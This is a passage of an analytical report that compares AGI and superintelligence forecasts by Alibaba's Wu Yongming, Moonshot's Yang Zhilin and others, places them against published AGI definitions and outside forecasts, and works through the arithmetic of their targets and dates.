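Wu's new argument was about how much thinking machines do. He estimated that they do less than 3% as much as humanity does and said that they could eventually do 1,000 times as much as humanity. According to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026), he also said that machine thinking could grow by tens of thousands of times and that machines would end up with 99.9% of cognitive work, as they already have of physical work. These figures all describe the same prediction. Going from 3% of human thinking to 1,000 times human thinking is a 33,000-fold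 increase, and it would give machines 1,000 out of every 1,001 units of thinking, or 99.9%.

The prediction has no date and no unit, and Wu's first speech is a poor basis for adding them. In that speech he said the consumption of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, was doubling every two to three months. A 33,000-fold increase takes about 15 doublings, so at that rate machines would reach Wu's figure between early 2029 and the middle of 2030. Wu never made this forecast, and it would be unreliable because it assumes that an extraordinary growth rate continues for years and that a token is a fixed amount of thinking.

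More thinking also doesn't necessarily mean better thinking, since a thousand times as many competent translators would still produce only competent translations. Wu expected quality to rise too. He said top-level thinking would change from a luxury into a commodity, with millions of AI scientists and experts in every field. That resembles the "super scientists" of 2025, though he now described them as something Alibaba could supply in bulk.

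Some press coverage still mentioned ASI. Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026) reported that Alibaba was planning a much larger model to handle "more complex, longer-horizon tasks" as it pursued artificial superintelligence. But the reference to superintelligence is in the reporter's words, and Yicai Global covered the same speech without using the term.

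Alibaba (2026) announced that Qwen 4 was in training and that the later Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 series would grow to between 5 and 10 trillion parameters. Its largest model at the time, Qwen3.8-Max, had 2.4 trillion, so the new ones would be roughly two to four times as large. Alibaba gave no release dates for models of these sizes, and it didn't say that a model with 10 trillion parameters would be AGI.

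Another speaker, Alibaba technical vice-president Zheng Bo, did make a dated prediction about technology. He said that within three years a single model would be able to generate images, video and music and to understand the world. Anyone will be able to check this in September 2029, except for the part about understanding the world, which is vague. Such a model would not necessarily be AGI.

Wu also set a new target for Alibaba Cloud to operate data centres with a total capacity of more than 20 gigawatts by 2032. According to Zhang, Nvidia had pledged $100 billion in 2025 to help OpenAI build at least 10 gigawatts, so Alibaba was aiming for twice as much. The new target is for capacity, the power that the sites can draw at full load, whereas the earlier tenfold target was for energy consumption, which also depends on how hard the sites run over the year. If they ran equally hard in 2022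 and 2032, the two targets would match only if Alibaba had about 2 gigawatts of capacity in 2022.

The 20-gigawatt target was in doubt after eight weeks. On 19 November 2026 Wu told analysts that policies on computing power had changed greatly around the world and that Alibaba might lower the target and reduce capital spending somewhat, according to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會｜擬下調算力目標及資本開支 押注平頭哥國產算力* (2026) linked this to new American export rules. Wu also lowered his forecast for cloud revenue growth in the next financial year from 50% to between 30% and 45%.

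He kept Alibaba's separate target of $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers in the financial year ending in March 2031, with a profit margin above 20%. The cloud unit's total revenue in the September quarter was equivalent to about $36 billion a year. Reaching $100 billion from there requires growth of roughly 28% a year, or somewhat more excluding sales to the rest of Alibaba. Alibaba can therefore meet the revenue target with slower growth, even if it builds fewer data centres than planned.

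### A strategy, or a case for selling cloud services?

Afra Wang sees the 2025 speech as a change in outlook and calls it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted ASI. The speech stood out because large Chinese technology companies had mostly stopped talking about grand visions of the future after Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticised China's financial regulators in 2020 and the stock-market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant collapsed. Wu also had a reputation for reserve and rarely spoke in public, yet he devoted his most prominent speech of the year to machines that surpass people. This is evidence about what Chinese executives feel able to say, but much weaker evidence about what Alibaba will do. Wang herself saw a wide gap between talk and products when she travelled in China that summer, including an ordinary air conditioner sold as a "DeepSeek AI" model.

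Alibaba's accounts are some evidence that it is serious. In the September quarter of 2026, the unit that contains its AI laboratory and AI applications lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion, according to 王. The cloud unit's profit margin of 14.5% implies a profit of about 8.8 billion yuan, too little to cover that loss. The online shops, which made a profit of nearly 39 billion yuan, are in effect paying for the AI. But some of the loss came from running the Qwen app, and a company can accept such losses to win customers, as Alibaba had just done in food delivery. The accounts don't show how much Alibaba spends on research aimed at AGI.

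The commercial reading has more in its favour. After describing the three stages, Wu spent much of the rest of the 2025 speech on why the world would need Alibaba's products. He said large models would become the next operating system, a "super AI cloud" would become the next computer, and only five or six companies in the world might be able to run one. Each stage of the roadmap requires more computing than the last, and Alibaba rents out computing. Forrester's *Alibaba Cloud’s Path To AI Native* (2025), an assessment by a research firm that advises technology buyers, made a similar distinction, describing ASI as possibly a distant goal and the cloud strategy as practical. Investors responded well to the speeches. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares were up 6.3% by late morning on the day of the 2025 speech and rose 5.1% on the day of the follow-up speech in 2026.

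Alibaba had also announced the 380 billion yuan budget in February 2025, seven months before Wu presented the three stages. When he explained the budget to analysts that August, he pointed to 26% growth in the cloud business and eight straight quarters in which AI revenue had more than doubled, according to 李's *吴泳铭：投入建设AI+云科技平台和大消费平台* (2025). He called the combination of AI and cloud computing the biggest opportunity in technology for the next ten years. These business reasons are enough to explain the budget, although they don't rule out AGI as a further motive.

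Alibaba (2026) took a similar tone in its results for the September quarter. Wu's statement was about revenue, chips and customer demand. Toby Xu, the finance chief, promised "disciplined investments" in AI, focused on return on capital. Neither man mentioned AGI or ASI in those remarks. The two sets of results show that Alibaba can defend its AI spending without mentioning superintelligence, but they are too few to show that it keeps the subject out of its dealings with investors.

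Joe Tsai, the chairman, has also emphasised economic uses, and at the 2026 conference he spoke of guiding AI "from technological breakthroughs toward value creation". That remark is compatible with Wu's roadmap but doesn't commit Tsai to any part of it. HKU Business School's *Alibaba Chairman Joe Tsai Spoke on Technological Drivers of China’s Economic Growth* (2025) describes an earlier event at the University of Hong Kong, two days before Wu's speech in Wuzhen, where Tsai discussed how technology would drive China's growth over the next ten years.

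The two readings can both be true. In Wu's scheme, AI reaches the third stage by working inside other companies and learning from their data, so selling cloud services is supposed to be part of the route to ASI. The same data centres can also serve cloud customers and train Qwen 5. The size of Alibaba's investment is therefore a poor test of its intentions, since much of this capacity would be sensible to build whether or not the company believed in superintelligence.

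We would learn more from how Alibaba divides its chips between customers and research. The best evidence so far is Lin Junyang's remark that deliveries used up most of his Qwen team's compute, which favours the commercial reading. Wu's decision in November 2026 to keep the revenue target while putting the data-centre target in doubt also favours it. But export rules forced that choice, so it is weak evidence of what he would do with enough chips for both.

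## Moonshot AI: AGI as a goal without an end point

Yang Zhilin has no staged roadmap like Wu's. He has explained his view of AGI in interviews, and it changed a good deal between them. In February 2024 he expected "some degree of AGI" within three years. By 2025 he described AGI as a direction, with no particular moment of arrival.

### Scaling and long context in 2024

Yang gave two long interviews in February 2024, when Moonshot was a year old and had 80 employees. The first was with Overseas Unicorn, a Chinese technology publication, and ChinaTalk published it in English as *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. The second, with Tencent News, came out eight days later.

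Yang told Overseas Unicorn that AGI and products were both goals in themselves, whereas Liang treats products as a by-product. Yang thought that a company that cared too little about its users might never reach AGI, because models need data on what people prefer and that data is scarce.

His technical case began with scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors shrink predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute. He said scaling was the only thing that had worked in 70 or 80 years of AI research. When Tencent News asked how likely it was that scaling would ultimately fail, he answered "about 0". That is the closest he came to a numerical probability, but it is about scaling, which could keep improving models for decades without producing AGI.

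Yang divided AGI technology into three layers. The bottom layer is training models to predict the next token at ever larger scale, which every developer does. The middle layer has two unsolved problems. One is finding a single way to represent everything, from a book to a 3D scene to the files on a hard drive. The other is overcoming the shortage of data by letting AI improve itself. Yang compared present AI to a box with a power cable and a data cable, and wanted the next generation to keep working with the data cable unplugged. The top layer is abilities that depend on the middle one, such as planning over many steps, acting as an agent and handling long context. The layers are ordered by dependency and Yang attached no dates to them, so they are not a stage scheme like Wu's.

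Context is the text a model can take into account at once. Yang gave it a much bigger role than its place in the top layer suggests, saying that every problem is essentially a long-context problem. Ten years earlier, a method called word2vec had worked with about five words at a time. Later designs raised this to about 20, then several dozen, then several thousand, and by 2024 models could handle hundreds of thousands. Yang said a context of a billion tokens would solve today's problems.

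Liang relies on continual learning to solve the Xiao Wang problem, but Yang wanted to keep a person's whole history with the model in its context. He thought this would eventually make fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) unnecessary. One attraction of this approach is that a model can't overwrite old knowledge if its parameters never change.

But a longer context alone can't be enough to make a model a colleague. If a new employee reads and hears 30,000 words a day, two months of work, or about 40 days, comes to 1.2 million words. According to Liu (2026), a writer who spent 100 hours inside the company for the magazine *Renwu*, Moonshot was already promoting a context of two million Chinese characters in early 2024, which is roughly the same amount of text. Kimi did not become a colleague as a result. Yang anticipated part of this objection by insisting that a model must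 also use a long context accurately. Even so, an employee learns a lot by trying things and seeing what goes wrong, and nobody can put that experience into a context before it has happened.

Yang also thought that context length grew exponentially, following a kind of Moore's law, but he gave no rate. His figures, from five words to the 200,000 characters that Kimi accepted in 2023, imply about 15 doublings in ten years, or one every eight months. At that pace, the 12 further doublings needed to reach a billion would take about eight years, until early 2032. Yang never drew this conclusion, and the early figures come from such different systems that the trend may mean little.

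### The dates Yang gave

The February interviews contain several other expectations with dates attached.

| Interview | What Yang expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| Overseas Unicorn | Moonshot can build a model trained with 10²⁶ calculations | Within a year |
| Overseas Unicorn | Models do most of their computing on data they generated themselves | 2025–2026 |
| Tencent News | One design handles every kind of data, and AI keeps improving without human data | Two to three years, possibly sooner |
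| Tencent News | "Some degree of AGI" | Within three years |

The first row is a resource target. The last is a weak arrival forecast whose period ends in February 2027. Yang explained that AI would be able to do many of the things people were doing at the time, and might do them better. He set no test for "some degree", so a sympathetic judge could say that AI that writes software already fulfills the forecast.

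The forecast about human data is easier to check, and it looks doubtful. DeepSeek's researchers were still labelling data in May 2026, so at least that company still relied on human data.

In the English translation of his remarks to Overseas Unicorn, Yang also says that true AGI still needs hundreds of billions of dollars, because models have to grow by at least two or three orders of magnitude. But he says that training GPT-4 cost tens of millions, and 100 to 1,000 times that is between $1 billion and $100 billion. Either he was counting much more than one training run, or the translator added a zero, an easy mistake because Chinese counts large sums in units of 100 million. Even tens of billions would probably be far more than the roughly $1.3 billion Moonshot had raised by then. Yang expected the business to earn the money along the way.

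He called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder* quotes a podcast from the same year in which he said AGI could be "the most valuable endeavor of the next decade". Both remarks are about how he wants to spend the decade and don't predict that AGI will take ten years.

### From reasoning to acting

In November 2024 Moonshot presented k0-math, a model that tries several approaches to a mathematical problem and checks its own work. When reporters asked how far away AGI was, Yang said it was still early days and gave no estimate in years. He thought training on ever more text had half a generation to one generation of progress left. He expected the next gains to come from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, so people don't have to write out every solution. Yang said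 100 labelled examples could have a very large effect because the AI does the rest of the thinking itself.

He saw this as scaling by another method, not as the end of scaling. His "about 0" is therefore very hard to test, because almost any way of spending more compute on a model would count as scaling.

A manager who met Yang two months later told Liu that the first thing Yang said after greeting him was "Reinforcement learning is the future." The manager was recalling this more than a year later, but it fits what Yang had said in public. The same month, DeepSeek's sudden fame changed Moonshot's priorities. The company had been spending tens of millions of yuan a month on advertising Kimi. When Liu later asked employees what mattered most, almost all said the model. In 2024 Yang had predicted that user data would one day matter more than improvements to the underlying model. He gave no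 date, so the prediction could still come true, but Moonshot shifted its effort toward improving the model.

The fullest statement of Yang's later view comes from an interview about Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025. The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook*, a newsletter summary, introduces him as the head of the lab behind K3, which makes the remarks look newer than they are. They date from 2025, a year before K3. The English quotations appear to be machine translations, since Anthropic's Claude is written as "Cloud", so the ideas are safer to rely on than the wording.

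In that interview, Yang distinguished reasoning from acting as an agent. He said Claude was not especially strong at reasoning but performed very well as an agent. He compared a model that only reasons to a brain in a fish tank, which can think ever longer without any contact with the outside world. An agent runs a search or some code, looks at the result and changes its next step. Both methods improve the answer by using more tokens before it is final, but an agent uses many of those tokens to try things out rather than just to think.

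This is a change from November 2024, when he said that thinking was far more important than interaction and that it determined the upper limit of what AI could do. The change is only partial, because his main example of interaction then was vision, and he had already listed contact with the outside world among the things AI still lacked. By 2025 he no longer treated that contact as secondary.

He also said it was an objective fact that developers had hit a "data wall", meaning that the supply of good text was growing too slowly. One of Moonshot's responses was to use a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. The usual optimiser, Adam, treats each parameter separately, while Moonshot's choice, Muon, accounts for how parameters depend on one another. Yang said a model learns about twice as much from the same data with Muon, so training on 30 trillion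 tokens is like training on 60 trillion. Developers can make this gain only once, so another doubling would require another invention or more data.

Programming is the easiest place to train agents, because a test shows at once whether the code works. Yang called it only the fingertips of a hand and said the target was a general agent that also happens to be excellent at programming. He pointed out that lawyers and designers already use coding tools for work unrelated to software. But a lawyer may wait years to find out whether a contract clause was good, and an agent would wait just as long for its reward, so Yang's method is most convincing for work that someone can check quickly.

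At Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, Yang said that making models more intelligent would require rebuilding basic parts of them, including the optimiser, and he grouped Moonshot's work under token efficiency, long context and clusters of agents, according to GMT8 Press' *Yang Zhilin disclosed Kimi's technical route at GTC* (2026). Later that month he told a reporter that the company was looking for ways to overhaul the core design of large models, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work*. Long context, which had been his answer to nearly everything in 2024, was now one of three lines of work.

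Moonshot's practice on open models also departed from what Yang said in 2024. He told Tencent News then that open models lagged behind closed ones, and that a company with a leading model would have little reason to give it away, though companies that were behind might. He may have been undecided, since AI Proem reports that he argued in the 2024 podcast that open source would help keep AI out of the hands of a few. Moonshot made K2 open, and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that on the day K3 came out in July 2026, the company promised to release the weights 11 days later. By Yang's earlier reasoning, a company that is behind would do this, but he may have changed his mind about what a leader gains from openness.

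### No stated plan for superintelligence

Yang does not name superintelligence as a goal in any of these interviews, and wanting AGI doesn't commit a company to pursuing it. He comes closest in the Overseas Unicorn interview, where he says that models at the level of GPT-6 and beyond could improve themselves completely, and that people could then break through the limits of their present abilities. GPT-6 was only a name for a distant model at the time. The passage resembles Wu's third stage, but Yang was describing where the technology might lead. He did not say that Moonshot would build such a system, or when.

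In the K2 interview, Yang answered a question about the dangers of AI, a subject nobody raised with Liang at the investor meeting. He said he did not think AI would destroy civilisation. He accepted that nobody could rule out risk, but thought people could do a lot about it.

### Does AGI have an end point?

Yang doesn't define AGI in any of these interviews. An employee told Liu that to her, AGI meant creating "N Einsteins" to work on humanity's hardest problems, but she was speaking only for herself.

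In the K2 interview, he said that AGI may be a direction, and that there may be no step after which it suddenly exists. He said that models already beat 99% of people in mathematics and programming contests, and that these victories came one at a time. He compared this with the steam engine, where the mechanical breakthrough came fast but the economy took a century to reorganise around it.

The AI Corner summarises this as the claim that AGI has no finish line, which is firmer than what Yang said. He was talking about a snowy mountain, an image he had used since 2024 for Moonshot's journey into the unknown. He said that the mountain might have no end, and that he didn't know but hoped it had none. He was reading *The Beginning of Infinity*, by the physicist David Deutsch, and had taken from it the idea that problems are inevitable but can be solved, with each solution leading to new problems.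 That can be true even if AI reaches human level on a particular date, just as medicine still had diseases to study after smallpox was eradicated.

Gradualism fits AI's progress so far well, since AI became very good at contest mathematics while it still struggled with ordinary office work. Liang also expects no critical point. But a gradual process can still cross a threshold at an identifiable time, as when a child grows past one metre. The difficulty with AGI is deciding where to set the threshold, and Yang doesn't set one.

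Without a defined end point for AGI, it is hard to see what could prove him wrong. AGI could still be the right direction if progress stalled in 2030, and if agents took over most office work in 2028, that would only count as further progress toward it. This leaves no standard for judging whether Moonshot is ahead of or behind its own expectations.

Even if AGI is a gradual process, people can still predict when particular abilities will arrive. Yang could decline to name a year for AGI and still say when he expects an agent to do a month of an accountant's work without correction. In 2024 he made a similar forecast, giving two to three years for AI that improves without human data.

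Such forecasts would test Yang's judgement about the technology, but they would not give a date for AGI unless he also said which abilities together are enough. Models now win mathematics contests, which once seemed a plausible item on that list, but Yang doesn't count this as reaching AGI.

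## How to put the statements on one scale

Liang has given years, Wu stages and a power target, and Yang a direction. To compare their claims, a reader has to write each one in the same form, without filling in what the speaker left out.

### The procedure

1. Find the original wording and the day on which the person said it.
2. Decide which of the five kinds of claim it is. If one speech contains two kinds, give each its own row.
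3. Write down the event that would make the claim true, in the speaker's own terms.
4. Record any probability the speaker gave, and any condition.
5. Convert relative years into calendar dates, counting from the day of the remark.
6. Leave blank whatever the speaker did not say.

Liang's best-known remark shows why the wording and the interview date matter. In ChinaTalk's translation he lists two, five or ten years. In the South China Morning Post's translation, which appears in The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits*, he says "two years, five years or even 10 years". The word "even" makes ten years sound like an outer limit, which the plain list doesn't. In both versions he adds that AGI will come within our lifetimes, so the three numbers are safe to use, but he did not clearly set a ten-year limit. The Star's article came out about seven months after the interview,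 so counting from its publication would make all three dates about seven months too late.

The table should keep words such as "likely" and "inevitable" rather than convert them to percentages. *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee* (Sun, 2024) covers a conference talk that Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, gave on 7 December 2024, so the seven years end in December 2031. "Likely" suggests better than even odds, but a specific figure such as 60% would be made up.

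### The statements in one table

An empty cell means that the speaker gave nothing to put there.

| Speaker and date | Kind of claim | What would make it true | Probability or condition | Calendar date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang (DeepSeek), July 2024 | Arrival forecast | AGI exists | | July 2026, July 2029 or July 2034; in any case "in our lifetimes" |
| Liang, May 2026 (leaked) | Stage scheme | Models learn continually, then develop their successors, then run robots | DeepSeek will "certainly" reach AGI if nobody leaves | |
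| Wu (Alibaba), September 2025 | Stage scheme | AI acts on its own, then surpasses people and improves itself | AGI is "inevitable" | |
| Wu, September 2025 | Resource target | Alibaba Cloud's data centres use ten times as much energy as in 2022 | | 2032 |
| Wu, September 2026 | Resource target | Alibaba Cloud has more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity | On 19 November 2026 Wu said that he might lower it | 2032 |
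| Yang (Moonshot), February 2024 | Arrival forecast | "Some degree of AGI" exists | | By February 2027 |
| Yang, 2025 | Goal statement | | | |
| Zhipu's chief executive | Goal statement | AI reaches the average human level across a wide range of abilities | Only if people define AGI concretely | |
| Yao Shunyu (Tencent), 2026 | Goal statement | China has a long-term AGI organisation | | |

Only two rows contain a date for AGI. Those dates come from remarks Liang and Yang made in 2024, and neither gave a date when he discussed AGI later.

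Zhipu has had AGI as its long-term goal since its founding and has its own internal framework for defining it, according to the interview in Geopolitechs. Its chief executive argues that once the definition is concrete, reaching AGI becomes a matter of time rather than principle. That is a claim that AGI is possible, and it would hold whether AGI took five years or fifty. Semafor reported that Zhipu also plans to spend the proceeds of its domestic stock-market listing on AGI, but we can't infer from this how long the work will take.

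Yao, a former OpenAI researcher who is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, told an event in Beijing that his "personal goal" was to establish a long-term AGI organisation in China, according to NDTV. Founding such an organisation would meet that goal even if it never built AGI. He was also speaking for himself, so the row is only weak evidence about Tencent. At the same event he suggested that China's advantage might lie in smaller, more efficient models that handle everyday tasks reliably, which is a sensible business plan but has no obvious connection with AGI.

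### Why Alibaba's 2032 is not a date for AGI

Wu's 2032 date for Alibaba is about electricity, so it isn't comparable with Liang's dates. Sorting it between Liang's July 2029 and July 2034 would wrongly suggest that Wu is slightly more optimistic than Liang's last date.

Press reports make the mistake easier. KrASIA wrote that energy consumption would grow tenfold by 2032 "to meet the arrival of the ASI era". TechNode reported the same target without linking it to superintelligence, and Afra Wang's translation of the speech doesn't include the energy figure. Even in KrASIA's wording, 2032 is the deadline for building the capacity to prepare for superintelligence, not a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

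To get from the target to a forecast, someone would have to supply several more numbers. The chance that AGI exists anywhere by the end of 2032 is

P(AGI) = P(AGI if Alibaba meets its target) × P(it meets the target) + P(AGI if it misses) × P(it misses).

Suppose two analysts both give Alibaba a 50% chance of meeting the target. The optimist thinks AGI has an 80% chance of existing by then if Alibaba succeeds and a 70% chance if it doesn't, since an American company might build it anyway. That comes to 75% overall. The sceptic's figures are 6% and 4%, which come to 5% overall. Both accept everything Alibaba has said about its data centres, so we can't infer from the target which of them is closer to Wu's own view.

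### Published definitions as yardsticks

Most of the speakers never define AGI precisely, so the table's weakest column is the one for what would make a claim true. Researchers have published definitions that can serve as common standards, although these also differ from each other.

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. A general system reaches a level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. From Level 2 upwards, the comparison is with adults who already have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people fluent in English. The right-hand column below places other people's wording on this scale. The match for OpenAI, whose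 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, comes from the paper. The other matches are approximate and based on comparing the wording.

| Level of general AI | Standard on most non-physical tasks | Nearest wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Yang's "some degree of AGI" |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Wu's AGI; High-Flyer's "human-level" AI |
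| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | OpenAI's charter |
| 5. Artificial superintelligence | Better than every human | Wu's ASI, apart from its self-improvement |

Morris and colleagues require neither physical skills nor actual use in the economy. They also propose no test. They expect that a system would have to pass a very high percentage of tasks, probably short of 100%, but don't say which tasks or exactly how many. Two people could therefore agree on Level 2 as the meaning of AGI and still disagree about whether a particular model has reached it. (The fourth level was "Virtuoso" in the original version, and Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* still uses that name.)

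*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a score instead. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides that into ten abilities worth 10% each, so a total of 100% means AGI. The abilities include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, vision, hearing and speed. They come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%.

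The total score rose 30 points in the 29 months between the two models. At that rate, it would gain the remaining 43 points in about 42 more months and reach 100% in early 2029. This projection is unreliable because three abilities did not improve at all between the two models: storing new long-term memories, retrieving old ones, and speed. They account for 23 of the 43 missing points, so if they stayed where they were and the other seven abilities reached full marks, the total would stop at 77%.

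The scores are also old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although developers had released much stronger models by then.

The total also depends on how you average the ten abilities. A plain average lets full marks in mathematics make up for a zero in memory. *Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, a response to the paper, combines a range of averages that differ in how much they let strengths make up for weaknesses. One of these is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes the whole average zero. GPT-5 scores 58% on the plain average (a point above the published total) but about 24% on the combined measure. A forecast of "50% AGI" would therefore be meaningless without the formula.

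Google DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes giving private tests of ten mental faculties to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. It would then report the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty, without combining the results into one score. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each one. This avoids arguments about averaging, but Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in existing tests of learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). DeepSeek's plan depends most on learning, and these gaps would make even a good result there hard to confirm from outside.

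### Where the companies' wording does not fit

Liang told investors that AGI must at least be able to learn continually. The closest match in Hendrycks and colleagues' list is long-term memory storage, which they describe as the ability to continually learn new information. Both GPT models scored zero on it. They and Liang agree that this ability is missing, but they give it very different weight. Perfect memory storage alone would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 67%. Liang expects a model that learns continually to be able to do everything people can do, which would require that one improvement to bring most of the other missing points too.

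Liang's plan differs from these frameworks in two other ways. He treats images and sound as extras that DeepSeek will build because users want them, while Hendrycks and colleagues give vision and hearing a fifth of the total score. A text-only model could therefore score at most 80%, and in practice less, because they also test working memory for pictures and sounds. Robots are the last step in Liang's plan, but none of these frameworks requires a robot body for AGI, so his most demanding version of AGI is harder to reach than the published ones in this respect.

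Wu describes AGI as having human-like general cognitive abilities, which fits Level 2 reasonably well, though he never said whether he meant those of a typical adult or a good professional. His remark about freeing people from 80% of routine work describes what happens after companies adopt AI. Morris and colleagues would still call a Level 2 system AGI if regulators kept it out of offices, even though it would free nobody from routine work. A system that outperformed everyone at everything but never changed after training would reach Level 5 without meeting Wu's description of ASI, because he expects ASI to improve itself.

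Yang's 2024 forecast that "some degree of AGI" would arrive within three years shows how much can depend on the choice of level. Morris and colleagues had classed ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI" (Level 1) in 2023, so if Yang meant Level 1, his forecast was already true when he made it. If he meant Level 2, AI would have to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks by February 2027 for the forecast to come true.

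People outside China have expressed views similar to his later one, that AGI is a direction. Scientific American quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2024 that he no longer thinks of AGI as "a moment in time". Morris and colleagues also argue for defining a path instead of a single end point, but they divide that path into levels.

Zhipu's standard is lower than Level 2, though the two appear close. Zhipu compares AI with the average person, whereas Morris and colleagues compare it with people who have the skill. The average person can't translate a Swedish contract, so an AI could match that person with almost no Swedish. To reach Level 2 in translation, it would have to do as well as a typical person who can translate from Swedish.

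### Updating Liang's three dates

Liang's remark is the only one in the table with several dates, so it can show how a forecast should change as time passes. He gave no probabilities, so this example assumes that AGI will arrive in July 2026, July 2029 or July 2034, each with a probability of one third.

If July 2026 passes without AGI, its third of the probability has to go to the other two dates. Each of them started with one third out of the two thirds still available, so each now has

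(1/3) ÷ (2/3) = 1/2.

The average waiting time, counted from July 2024, also rises from (2 + 5 + 10) ÷ 3, or five years and eight months, to (5 + 10) ÷ 2, or seven and a half years. This moves the expected date back 22 months, from March 2030 to January 2032, although Liang hasn't withdrawn anything.

On these assumptions, Liang gave AGI a two-in-three chance of not arriving by July 2026, so its absence at that date is only slight evidence against his remark. A rival forecaster who was certain that AGI would take more than two years would have given the same outcome a probability of 1 rather than 2/3, so the evidence favours the rival by only 3 to 2. A reader who had trusted the two forecasts equally would now put 60% probability on the rival's and 40% on Liang's.

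The equal thirds also leave out the end of Liang's sentence, about our lifetimes. A reader could account for it by adding a fourth possibility, "later than 2034", so that Liang could still be right if AGI hasn't arrived by July 2034. If each of the four gets a quarter, the remaining three rise to a third each when the first date passes without AGI. The chance of AGI by July 2034 then falls from 75% to 67%. With equal thirds, it stayed at 100% because the assumptions allowed no later date.

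Whether July 2026 passed without AGI depends on the definition. It almost certainly did by the minimum standard that Liang gave investors in May 2026, because he said then that nobody had a working method for continual learning, and there is no sign that anyone found one in the next two months. The two remaining dates should then get 50% each. If AGI means Level 1, chatbots had reached it before the interview, so there was nothing left to forecast. Level 2 is harder to judge without an agreed test. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the best models of July 2026 reached Level 2 should leave 20% on the first date and put 40% on each of the others. Each update is correct for its definition, but we can't tell from what Liang said in 2024 which definition to use.

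### Outside forecasts

Forecasts from elsewhere give the companies' dates some context, provided that each keeps its own definition.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The target combines a date with an ability, which the five kinds of claim don't cover neatly. It also concerns only one occupation, and a system could do AI research very well but still be poor at most of the other work in OpenAI's definition of AGI.

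Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts and keep a public record of their accuracy, has a question on when the first general AI system will be announced. The system must pass a long conversation test against expert judges, do well on academic and programming questions, and use a robot to assemble a complicated model car. The robot requirement makes this standard closer to Liang's whole staircase than to the Levels of AGI. Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general AI", which has an easier standard that doesn't require a robot.

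The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It also surveyed superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's definition requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Level 3 has the same performance standard, but Morris and colleagues require AI to meet it only on most tasks.

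| Source and date | What has to exist | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company target |
| Metaculus, 26 July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | About 1,800 forecasters |
| Lee (01.AI), December 2024 | AGI | December 2031 | One person's forecast |
| Metaculus, 26 July 2026 | A first general AI system, including a robot | October 2032 | About 1,900 forecasters |
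| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI better than top professionals at all mainly non-physical jobs | 2047 | Superforecasters' median, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | The same | 2050 | Experts' median, if it arrives before 2100 |

The 22-year gap between the first and last rows comes partly from a real disagreement about the speed of progress and partly from a difference in what people are forecasting. Someone could expect an automated AI researcher in 2028 and, without contradicting themselves, doubt that AI will beat the best medical office staff, tax lawyers and literary translators at all their work before the 2040s. They would have to assume that automated research won't speed up everything else much, which Liang rejects.

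The 2050 figure assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. If half of that 80% falls by 2050, the unconditional chance of AGI by then is about 40%. The unconditional median would come later, in the year when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. These figures are approximate because the panel's two medians may come from different people. The experts may also be too cautious, since the institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

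Liang's three dates, read as a loose list, commit him to very little. His boldest claim, compared with these figures, is that AGI *will* happen "in our lifetimes". He was 40 in early 2025, according to The Star, so if he lives to 80, that means by about 2065. The median expert on the panel gives a 20% chance that AGI won't have arrived even by 2100. The gap between them could be smaller if Liang had a lower standard in mind than beating top professionals in every office job.

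## How far the companies' models are from the frontier

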